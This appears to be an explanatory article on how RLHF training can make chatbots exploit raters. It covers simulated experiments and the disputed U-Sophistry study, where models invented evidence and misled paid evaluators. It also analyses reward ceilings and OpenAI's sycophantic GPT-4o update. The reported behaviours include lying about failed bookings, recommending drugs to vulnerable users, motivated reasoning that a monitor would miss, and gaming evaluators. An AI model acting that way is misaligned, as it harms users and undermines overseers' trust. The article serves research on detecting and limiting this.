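Even the models trained with only exploitable users showed modest changes, but some of their harmful behaviour spread beyond the conversations they had trained on, as other studies of reward hacking have also found. The model trained on advice, which had never been trained on booking, consistently lied about failed bookings, and its average rating in that setting was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original. The model trained on therapy with all users exploitable scored 9.56 in the political setting, almost as high as the model trained in that setting. The 2% model's ratings outside therapy hardly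 changed.

A developer can have another language model check the trained chatbot's conversations instead of using general tests. This detected open encouragement of harm in the therapy and political settings, but often missed subtler steering in the other two settings. It requires prompts like those used in training, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

Asking the chatbot about its behaviour is unreliable too. When the researchers asked a trained model whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no. In one conversation, they told it that it had given opposite advice to users with different traits. It replied that it had tailored its answer to this user's need for validation, and defended doing so.

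### Reasoning that justifies the harm

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its reasoning before answering. Its training had not included any written reasoning. They wanted to know whether this would improve its advice, and whether the reasoning would reveal a plan to manipulate.

It almost never led to better advice. In one case, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days was afraid of losing his job and asked about taking a small amount to stay awake. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the reasoning included a claim that methamphetamine was the only way to keep his income and a plan to leave out the drug's dangers. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the reasoning included a plan to warn him about a relapse.

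The model's reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. To make the advice as hard as possible to justify this way, the researchers wrote a profile stating that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 answers. In one, its reasoning was that the doctors were wrong. In another, the reasoning reversed their warning, stating that he would die without the drug.

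Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to believe. In rare cases, the reasoning included an explicit plan to exploit the user's vulnerabilities, with no claim that this would help the user.

These texts are weak evidence of intent. Earlier studies have shown that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, and the researchers say this prevents firm conclusions. Their prompt may also have shaped the results. A simpler request for reasoning had produced only vague justifications, so they told the model to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. Having to supply one motive after another may have led the model to invent some of them.

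Asking for reasoning can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The trained booking assistant usually made up information about a successful search when it did not write out its reasoning. It stopped inventing details when it did, but still did not mention the error.

A model's reasoning can mislead developers even when it contains no sign of bad intent. A monitor that checks for plans to deceive would miss a sincere argument for giving someone a dangerous drug.

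### Simulated users and contrived settings

All the ratings in these experiments came from simulated users, whose instructions largely determined what they would reward. In the booking setting, the rating model was told that the user did not like errors. In the therapy setting, it was told which kind of advice each group wanted. The experiments therefore show what training does if some users reward such answers, but they provide no evidence that real users do.

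Williams and colleagues accept that their users do not represent people in general. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers, since 2% was enough for the model to learn to target them. They expect that some do, because people like validation, rate advice before its consequences appear and cannot see everything a chatbot does. Some may also reward harmful answers on purpose.

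This reply is convincing about the existence of such users but leaves open how strong their preferences are. In the café example, the threshold for validation is

others' loss / (others' loss + exploitable users' gain) = 6 / (6 + 5)

If exploitable users gained only 0.7 points from validation and the others still lost 6, the threshold would rise from 55% to 90%. If exploitable users made up 2% of all users, a cue would have to be 420 times as common among them as among the others to reach that threshold. Cheng and colleagues measured an average gain of about 0.7 points in their live chats, converted to a ten-point scale, although a small minority could have much stronger preferences.

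Real people are also less consistent than the simulated users. After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether exploitability might depend on a person's state, just as hunger makes it harder to refuse bacon. Carroll answered that fixed character traits determined it in the simulation. If real users are exploitable only on bad days, a user's profile would be a less reliable cue, though the wording of the current message might be a better one.

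The settings are artificial in other ways. The booking software always failed, and harmful actions in the advice setting always led to a pleasant experience, which the user then reported. Conversations lasted one or two turns, so users never discovered that they had no reservation. A company that counted later complaints might penalize the model for lying about the booking. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use.

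They did not run such experiments because repeatedly releasing a chatbot and collecting ratings would be expensive, and testing harmful advice on real people could be unethical. They instead cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training led models to mislead paid human evaluators. They consider the result a conservative estimate because a policy normally can't adapt to an individual annotator. But for the same reason, the experiment can't confirm that a policy would learn to target a few exploitable people.

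It is also unclear how the results carry over to stronger training methods and larger models. Williams and colleagues expect better algorithms to find manipulative strategies more easily, especially in long conversations. When they tried conversations of up to 10 turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Larger models may be better at recognising exploitable users from subtle cues, but their safety training may also be harder to undo.

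Finally, user ratings were the only reward in the main experiments, whereas the ChatGPT update of April 2025 combined them with other signals. In the café example, a second signal that deducted more than 5 points for validating an unsound plan would remove the incentive to do so. But the grader producing that signal would have to recognise the bad advice, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to do in the booking setting, even when it was shown the error message.

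## How reward ceilings change the incentive

A developer who can't reliably recognise bad advice can still limit the reward it earns. Training favours an answer that exploits the rater only if that answer scores higher than an honest answer to the same message. The incentive to exploit the rater grows with headroom, which is the reward available above what an honest answer already earns.

### What determines the headroom

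Headroom, the most a trick can gain over the best honest answer, depends on three ceilings: the top of the rating scale, the highest rating an honest answer can get, and any cap the trainer puts on the reward. Suppose ratings go up to 10 and the trainer sets no cap. If the best honest answer gets a 9, a trick can gain at most 1 point. If it gets a 3, a trick can gain up to 7. With the KL penalty coefficient β set to 1, full optimisation would multiply the odds of the trick against the honest answer by at most e^1, or about 2.7, in the first case and e^7, or about 1,100, in the second.

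Honest answers can score near the top when the chatbot can provide what the user wants, but not when the truth is unwelcome, such as when a booking has failed. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the original chatbot could gain about 7 rating points in the booking setting and less than 2 in the advice setting. Training added 5.37 and 1.15 points, respectively. A chatbot can also have a lot of room to raise its ratings on hard questions, because it may score low if it admits that it doesn't know the answer. This may have contributed to the results of the disputed question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues.

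The top of the rating scale limits how high the reward can go only if the rating itself is the reward. A reward model trained on comparisons has no highest score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer scores 4.6 points more than another if raters prefer it 99% of the time, and 6.9 points more if they prefer it 99.9% of the time. If they always prefer it, the gap has no limit.

A developer can also reduce headroom by making honest answers more useful. In the earlier example, an exploitable café owner rates honest advice 4 and validation 9, so the headroom is 5. If the honest answer also suggested a cheaper site for the second branch and she rated it 6, the headroom would fall to 3.

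### A cap at the value of an honest answer

The simplest trainer's cap replaces every score above some level with that level. Its effect is easy to calculate in the jargon example, where 10% of the base policy's answers are flattering. Candid answers score 0.5 and flattering ones 0, except for one in twenty that scores 3 because of its jargon. A cap at 0.5 brings the jargon answers down to the same score as the candid ones. At an optimisation pressure of 2, a jargon answer then has a weight of about 2.7, like a candid one, instead of 403. Flattering answers have an average weight of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.7 ≈ 1.09, and their share is

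0.1 × 1.09 / (0.1 × 1.09 + 0.9 × 2.72) ≈ 4%

Without the cap, the share was 46%. Other caps give these shares of flattering answers:

| Cap | Pressure 2 | Pressure 4 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A cap of 1 leaves half a point of headroom. That makes little difference at moderate pressure, but at a pressure of 10 nearly half the answers are flattering. A cap of 0.25 leaves no headroom, but it halves the advantage of candid answers over ordinary flattery, so training reduces flattery more slowly. With a cap of 0, all answers score the same, so training changes nothing.

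Even the best cap can only remove the incentive to use an exploit, without creating an incentive to avoid it. The jargon answers score exactly as well as the candid ones, so they remain at about 0.5% of all answers.

### Users who value honesty differently

Every candid answer in the jargon example is worth the same, so one cap works for all of them. Setting a cap is harder when users differ. Most café owners give honest advice an 8 and validation a 2. A cap at 8 suits these owners, but with an exploitable owner, validation still earns 8 while honest advice earns 4, so the model gains 4 by validating.

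Lower caps reduce this gain, but they also reduce the loss from validating the wrong person. Both affect how sure the policy must be, from cues in the message, that it is dealing with an exploitable owner before validation pays. The last column shows how many times as common a cue must be among exploitable owners as among the others if 2% of owners are exploitable:

| Cap | Gain with an exploitable owner | Loss with another owner | Certainty needed | How distinctive the cue must be |
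|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 55% | 59 times |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 60% | 74 times |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 98 times |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 147 times |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | never pays | – |

Only a cap of 4 or lower removes the incentive completely. But then the policy gets no more reward for advice that the other owners would rate 8 than for advice they would rate 4. If some owner rated honest advice only 3, the policy could still gain a point under a cap of 4. A ceiling that suits everyone would have to vary by conversation, and the developer would have to know what an honest answer was worth in each one.

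### A reference answer for each question

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, set a separate ceiling for each question by comparing every answer with a reference answer. They count an answer as good if raters would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score and r_ref the reference's. Their ideal policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by the probability that the answer is good, raised to the power 1/β. The best policy under the usual objective multiplies it by e^(reward/β), so the two policies match if

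reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

This transformed reward rises almost one for one with the original score when an answer scores well below the reference, then levels off just under zero. An answer five points below the reference gets −5.01, one with the same score as the reference gets −0.69, and one five points above gets −0.01. However much the reward model overrates an answer, its transformed reward can be at most 0.69 points higher than that of an answer that scores the same as the reference. With β at 1, this advantage can at most double the overrated answer's odds relative to the other answer. With β at 0.1, it can still multiply those odds by about 1,000, so the ceiling doesn't replace the KL penalty.

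Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two good answers, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the original scores with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by ten, although a person might barely notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Training on the transformed reward multiplies those odds by 1.01.

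To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from Anthropic's 2022 assistant work. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they drew 64 answers to each prompt from the base policy, scored them, and trained a model to estimate the 85th percentile of the scores. Policies trained on the transformed reward did better at every level of KL divergence, according to both a larger PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model. They also used fewer shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a professional.

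The larger reward model had learned from the same ratings as the smaller one used in training. It could detect some of the smaller model's flaws, but it would have shared any bias toward flattery that came from the raters.

The method also depends on the reference answer being honest. If 20% of the base policy's answers to a message are flattering and the reward model scores them highest, the answer at the 85th percentile is flattering. A candid answer that scores five points lower then gets a reward of −5.01, compared with −0.69 for the flattering one, so the flattering answer keeps 4.3 points of its five-point advantage.

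The transformation can also be used to combine several rewards. Suppose one reward model predicts whether the user will like an answer and another predicts whether it is accurate. A flattering answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference on the first and 45% on the second, while a candid one has a 90% chance on each. The original scores, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both answers, because the flattering answer's very high approval score offsets its poor accuracy. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.45 for the flattering answer and 0.81 for the candid one. With β at 1, training raises the odds of the candid answer over the flattering one by a factor of 1.8. The calculation assumes that the two judgements are independent for a given answer.

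### Training towards a target score

A trainer can stop optimizing for a reward once it reaches a chosen level, without changing the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define the proxy point as the score beyond which a higher proxy reward means worse true performance. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other measures of the text's quality and diversity as a stand-in for human judgement.

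Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the base policy while requiring both rewards to hit their proxy points. Each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training. The weight rises when the average reward is below its target and falls when it is above. If the weight turns negative, training pushes the reward back down.

This method, and a variant that required the rewards to be at least as high as the targets, performed better than ordinary PPO. The first method kept its advantage when Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long. A variant closer to a simple ceiling, which maximised both rewards but kept each at or below its target, did not do as well. The researchers believe its training was less stable.

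The targets had to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, performance rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. When they set them 10% too high, the policy passed the proxy points, beyond which the rewards were no longer useful, and its performance suffered. The two rewards also affected each other's proxy points, and targets estimated from both together worked better than targets estimated separately.

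Finding the proxy points took ten training runs and repeated checks against the stand-in for human judgement. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that adjusts its targets within a single run, but it still needs some access to the true measure of quality. For a chatbot that flatters its users, people who can recognise flattery would have to check its responses regularly.

The targets apply to average rewards, so they don't limit the reward for any one answer. In the café example, the average rating is 7.92 when everyone gets honest advice. If that were the target, the policy could still validate only the exploitable owners and hit the target by giving everyone else slightly worse advice.

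A target has less effect with one reward model than with several. It only sets the optimisation pressure, because the policy closest to the base policy that reaches a given average reward has the same exponential form as it would without a target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model, based on a language model, and a gold reward model to locate the proxy point.

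### Rewards between 0 and 1

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of limiting reward in the same setting. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. They used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to judge how often the policy's answers were better after reinforcement learning than before.

Their first test was a plain cap that replaced every score above 5 with 5. It had a similar effect to raising the KL penalty tenfold: the proxy reward was lower, but the policy won more comparisons. They then tested a method of their own, Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses the probability that an answer would beat a reference answer from the base policy:

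reward = σ(r − r_ref)

The reward is always between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit. It changes fastest when an answer is about as good as the reference, as most are at the start of training, and flattens as answers improve. Fu and colleagues averaged over ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well.

They tested the policies on two public benchmarks after one pass through the training data. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and the MT-Bench scores are out of 10:

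| Reward used in training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid reward | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Without a ceiling, the policies' answers became almost worthless. One policy trained on the original scores was asked to help with a presentation on chips in aerospace and defence, and it wrote about "captivating cosmic threads", much like the jargon answer in the café example. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and it described Caribbean beaches at length but gave no comparison.

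Clipping also caps rewards, but it failed. It limited scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, which rises as the policy learns to score higher. The cap rises with the average and may never stop an exploit from earning more reward. For example, if the average goes from 1 to 5 while the standard deviation stays at 1, the cap goes from 2 to 6.

Fu and colleagues also compared the probabilities used by PAR with the actual win rates. The two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8, but above that the probabilities were higher than the policy's win rates. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, so in this setting the overestimation began at a modest lead. Under PAR, a policy at that level can increase its reward by only another 0.2, however much higher its original score goes.

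In longer training, PAR's win rate held up during a second pass through the data, while those of the two next-best methods declined. PAR's best checkpoint was not much better than those of other methods, but its policy stayed near its peak for longer, which was the main advantage because it gave a developer more time to stop training. The only human evidence is a check on another dataset, in which two of the authors judged 200 comparisons. They preferred the trained policy's answer in 70% and 71.5% of them, close to the 68.5% from the language model used as the judge there.

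Some of PAR's benefit may have little to do with incentives. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to erratic updates. A bounded reward would reduce this instability even if the reward model had no flaw to exploit.

Neither Fu and colleagues nor the two earlier studies measured sycophancy or manipulation. The link between ceilings and flattery therefore rests on calculations like those for the café owners and indirect evidence that ceilings reduced other kinds of reward hacking.

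### How normalisation can undo a ceiling

A ceiling reduces the incentive to exploit a rater only if the training algorithm responds to the size of the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that does without a critic, draws a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates for each

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Updates make answers with a positive advantage more likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the café owner. Seven are candid and get the same score, and the eighth flatters her and scores d points higher. The group average is d/8 above the candid answers' score, so the flattering answer is 7d/8 above the average. The standard deviation is √7 × d/8. The flattering answer's advantage is its distance above the average divided by the standard deviation, which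 is √7, or about 2.65, whether d is 0.1 or 5.

Reducing the headroom from 5 points to 0.1 therefore makes no difference to this update. A sigmoid has the same weakness, because it shrinks the lead without eliminating it. A hard cap at the value of the candid answers does survive normalisation: all eight answers then tie and every advantage is zero. (GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so it also ignores extremely small leads.)

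The example is extreme because real answers rarely tie. If the seven candid answers' scores had a standard deviation of 1, a flattering answer 0.1 points above their average would have an advantage of only 0.09, while one 5 points above it would have an advantage of 2.3. Ceilings therefore still matter under GRPO when the answers differ in other ways, and they matter least when the answers are otherwise equally good.

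In Fu and colleagues' experiments, PAR made less difference with GRPO than with PPO. When they trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on the original scores, but ended at 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, the original scores worked slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. They attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, but normalisation may be another reason. Their PPO also normalises advantages, but across a batch of different prompts, so a large lead on one prompt still counts for more than a small lead on another.

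A similar problem can arise when a trainer enforces a limit with multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how to combine rewards in GRPO so that raising a multiplier strengthens enforcement.

Methods that use only the order of the scores ignore the size of the headroom. In best-of-N selection with a single reward, applying a sigmoid to the scores does not change which answer ranks first. Wang and colleagues did improve best-of-N results with their transformation, but they were adding two rewards, and transforming rewards before adding them can change the order of the answers. Williams and colleagues also chose their training examples by rank, which may help explain why their chatbot learned harmful behaviour in the advice setting, where it had less than 2 points to gain.

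### Limiting probabilities instead of rewards

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, presented in 2016, limits how much more likely an action can become than it was in a base distribution, rather than how much reward it can earn. The base distribution might represent what a person would be likely to do. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser ranks the actions in this distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top part. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%.

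A 0.1-quantiliser can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If some actions cause hidden harm, the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantiliser, it is at most 100 times. Taylor proved that quantilisers are optimal among strategies whose expected harm is limited in this way. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful for the guarantee to hold, as long as the base distribution seldom chooses them.

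In the jargon example, jargon answers score highest and candid answers next, and the base policy gives a jargon answer 0.5% of the time. A 0.5-quantiliser gives one 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantiliser 5% and a 0.01-quantiliser 50%. The last is a hundredfold increase, which is disastrous here because jargon answers were not rare enough under the base policy. If every flattering answer scored higher than every candid one, and the base policy flattered 10% of the time, a 0.1-quantiliser would always flatter.

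A bounded reward gives a similar guarantee when the trainer uses a KL penalty. If rewards span a range of R points and the penalty has weight β, the best policy makes no answer more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. Under PAR, where the range is 1, the limit is 2.7 with β at 1 and about 22,000 with β at 0.1. Fu and colleagues set β at 0.005 in their main comparison, which gives e^200, a limit too large to matter. PAR's good results there probably came from the flattening reward and limited training, so they don't guarantee that a fully optimised policy would be safe.

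MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition matters in conversations because a chatbot that used a 0.1-quantiliser separately for each of ten replies could make a particular sequence of replies up to 10^10 times as likely. An exploit that built up gradually could therefore become common even if no single reply became more than ten times as likely.

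### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling that is too low stops useful learning. Wang and colleagues saw this risk when they used zero as the reference for every prompt and got worse results than with the original scores. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so zero might be an excellent score on one prompt and a poor one on another. If zero is a poor score for a prompt, the reward levels off while the answers still need improvement, and if it is an excellent score, the transformation has almost no effect.

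Even a well-placed ceiling makes it harder to tell good answers from excellent ones. Under PAR, an answer 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.95 and one 5 points above gets 0.99, so the policy has only a weak incentive to produce the second, even if it really is better. A hard cap gives both answers the same reward, and if every answer to a prompt reaches the cap, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

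A reward ceiling does more harm when high scores still reflect quality. In Fu and colleagues' main experiments they did not, so little was lost by adding a ceiling. Where the reward model still scores excellent advice reliably, the same ceiling would discard useful information. Fu and colleagues do not establish how quickly the reward should level off. They tested only conversational data, not reasoning tasks, in which a correct solution may be far better than a plausible one.

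## What has been seen with real people

Most of the evidence that training can exploit raters comes from calculations, reward models and simulated users, but two well-documented cases involve real people. In one, researchers trained small language models and paid 45 people to check the answers. In the other, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily.

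### Paid evaluators and convincing mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a policy better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, even when nobody is trying to cause this. They called the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by asking for deception in the prompt or by designing a reward that was easy to hack.

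Their reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer, and the other answer was the most popular wrong one. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

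Both policies were open models with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in that task and the other on about 39,000 general comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 if it didn't. This crude rule matched a person's verdict almost as well as a second person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

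The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the policy before or after reinforcement learning. They earned more for correct verdicts. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it.

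| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the policies' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained policy's answers, which is worse than random guessing. The increase in the last column can't come from a change in which questions the policy failed, because that column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

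Evaluators' comments suggest how the trained policies misled them. The reading policy invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator gave an argument's made-up economic statistics as a reason for agreeing with it.

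The trained policy's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on testing them. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier program was clear enough that its mistake was easy to see.

Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Wen and colleagues had also hired 65 people, given each of them practice questions and dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and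 wrote slightly more tests.

Training did not use these evaluators' verdicts on the final answers. The policies learned tricks that worked on a stand-in for human raters, and the same tricks then worked on people. This matters because many reward model exploits, such as repeating one word, would not fool anyone who looked at the answer.

In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the policies for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the trained policies' wrong answers misled people much less often than in the main experiment. The misleading answers therefore seem to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

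The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. It did little better than guessing on the policy trained with RLHF.

### A dispute over missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this result may come from faults in the training setup. They ran the experiment's code for the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even before reinforcement learning, the model supplied with the code chose B 88.5% of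 the time.

The code turned out to shorten the stories drastically before giving them to the policy. It used a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to determine the correct answer, and in about 88% of cases it did not. A policy that answered the other 12% perfectly and guessed the rest would be right

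0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 50% = 56%

of the time. The original policy started at about 52%, so it had little room to improve, except by picking up hints from the wording of the questions.

The reward model received even less. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story. It could not distinguish an invented quotation from a real one, so a correct answer could score higher than a wrong one only if its argument sounded more convincing. The policy could rarely work out the right answer and was not reliably rewarded when it did, so almost the only way to raise its score was to argue more persuasively.

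Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full stories to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which is limited to 4,096 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process 128,000. Finally, they rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again trained without the full stories.

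| Run | Stories | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, missing for the reward model | Old | About 50% | Yes |
| Corrected | Complete for both | New | 72% | No |
| Partly corrected | Shortened for the policy, missing for the reward model | New | Little better than chance | No |

In the corrected run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, but it hardly improved without the full stories.

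The missing text alone can't explain the reward hacking, because the hacking didn't return when the researchers removed the text again in the partly corrected run. The new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but the researchers changed both at once and can't say which mattered. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappeared after a change of model or a modest change of prompt.

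Chandna and colleagues also used a stricter test for hacking than the original claim called for. They looked for accuracy falling as the reward rose, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy stuck near 50% accuracy could still have become more persuasive. In the corrected run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and these may have been more or less convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues did not test either run's answers on people and re-ran only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days.

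The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that evaluators struggled with, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, the original team defended the missing text as part of the design. They wanted to simulate flawed supervision, because raters short of time can't check a long article for every answer. They said that shortening text is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They still considered the effect on people unintended because they had neither asked for deception nor rewarded it directly.

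This defence works better for the reward model than for the policy. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had not read the full stories either, though they had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Inventing quotations is risky if a hurried rater checks even one in ten, but it is never risky with a reward model that lacks the story. Hiding most of the story from the policy just prevents it from finding the right answer, which has nothing to do with hurried raters.

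The two sides also disagree about whether the original paper disclosed these choices. Chandna and colleagues write that it never mentions them. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, which did include part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for an abbreviation.

The critics didn't challenge the measurements of people, so those still stand. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies. The programming result also largely holds, though nobody has repeated it with complete problem descriptions. The claim that standard training would have this effect by default no longer has good support, and the size of the effect in the reading task is weak evidence about other systems.

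The experiment is better evidence about the narrower case where the grader can't check an answer and the policy usually can't find the right one. This is an extreme case of the hidden-information problem that Lang and colleagues analysed. The missing text probably made the effect larger, so the result doesn't seem to be the conservative estimate that Williams and colleagues thought it was.

### The GPT-4o update

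Chandna and colleagues accept that the underlying danger is real and say that training on user feedback has already led commercial chatbots to mislead people. The best-known example of such training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using the chatbot each week.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It later wrote that the new version not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

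By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How the reward changed

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

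A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal scores candid advice 1 point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 3 points above candid advice. If the thumbs signal has weight w, flattery leads by

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

Flattery trails by 0.2 points at a weight of 20% and leads by 0.2 points at 30%. OpenAI's posts don't give the weights it used, so nobody outside the company can tell how close they were to the point where flattery starts to lead.

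It's also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days before the detailed one, describes the ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. The detailed post describes them as an additional reward signal introduced by this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither post explains the difference.

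Memory may have contributed too, much as user profiles did in the simulations. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report in either post whether the update flattered some kinds of users more than others. The episode is therefore evidence that a deployed chatbot became more sycophantic overall, but not that it learned to target an exploitable minority.

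### Tests that favoured flattery

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group that tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

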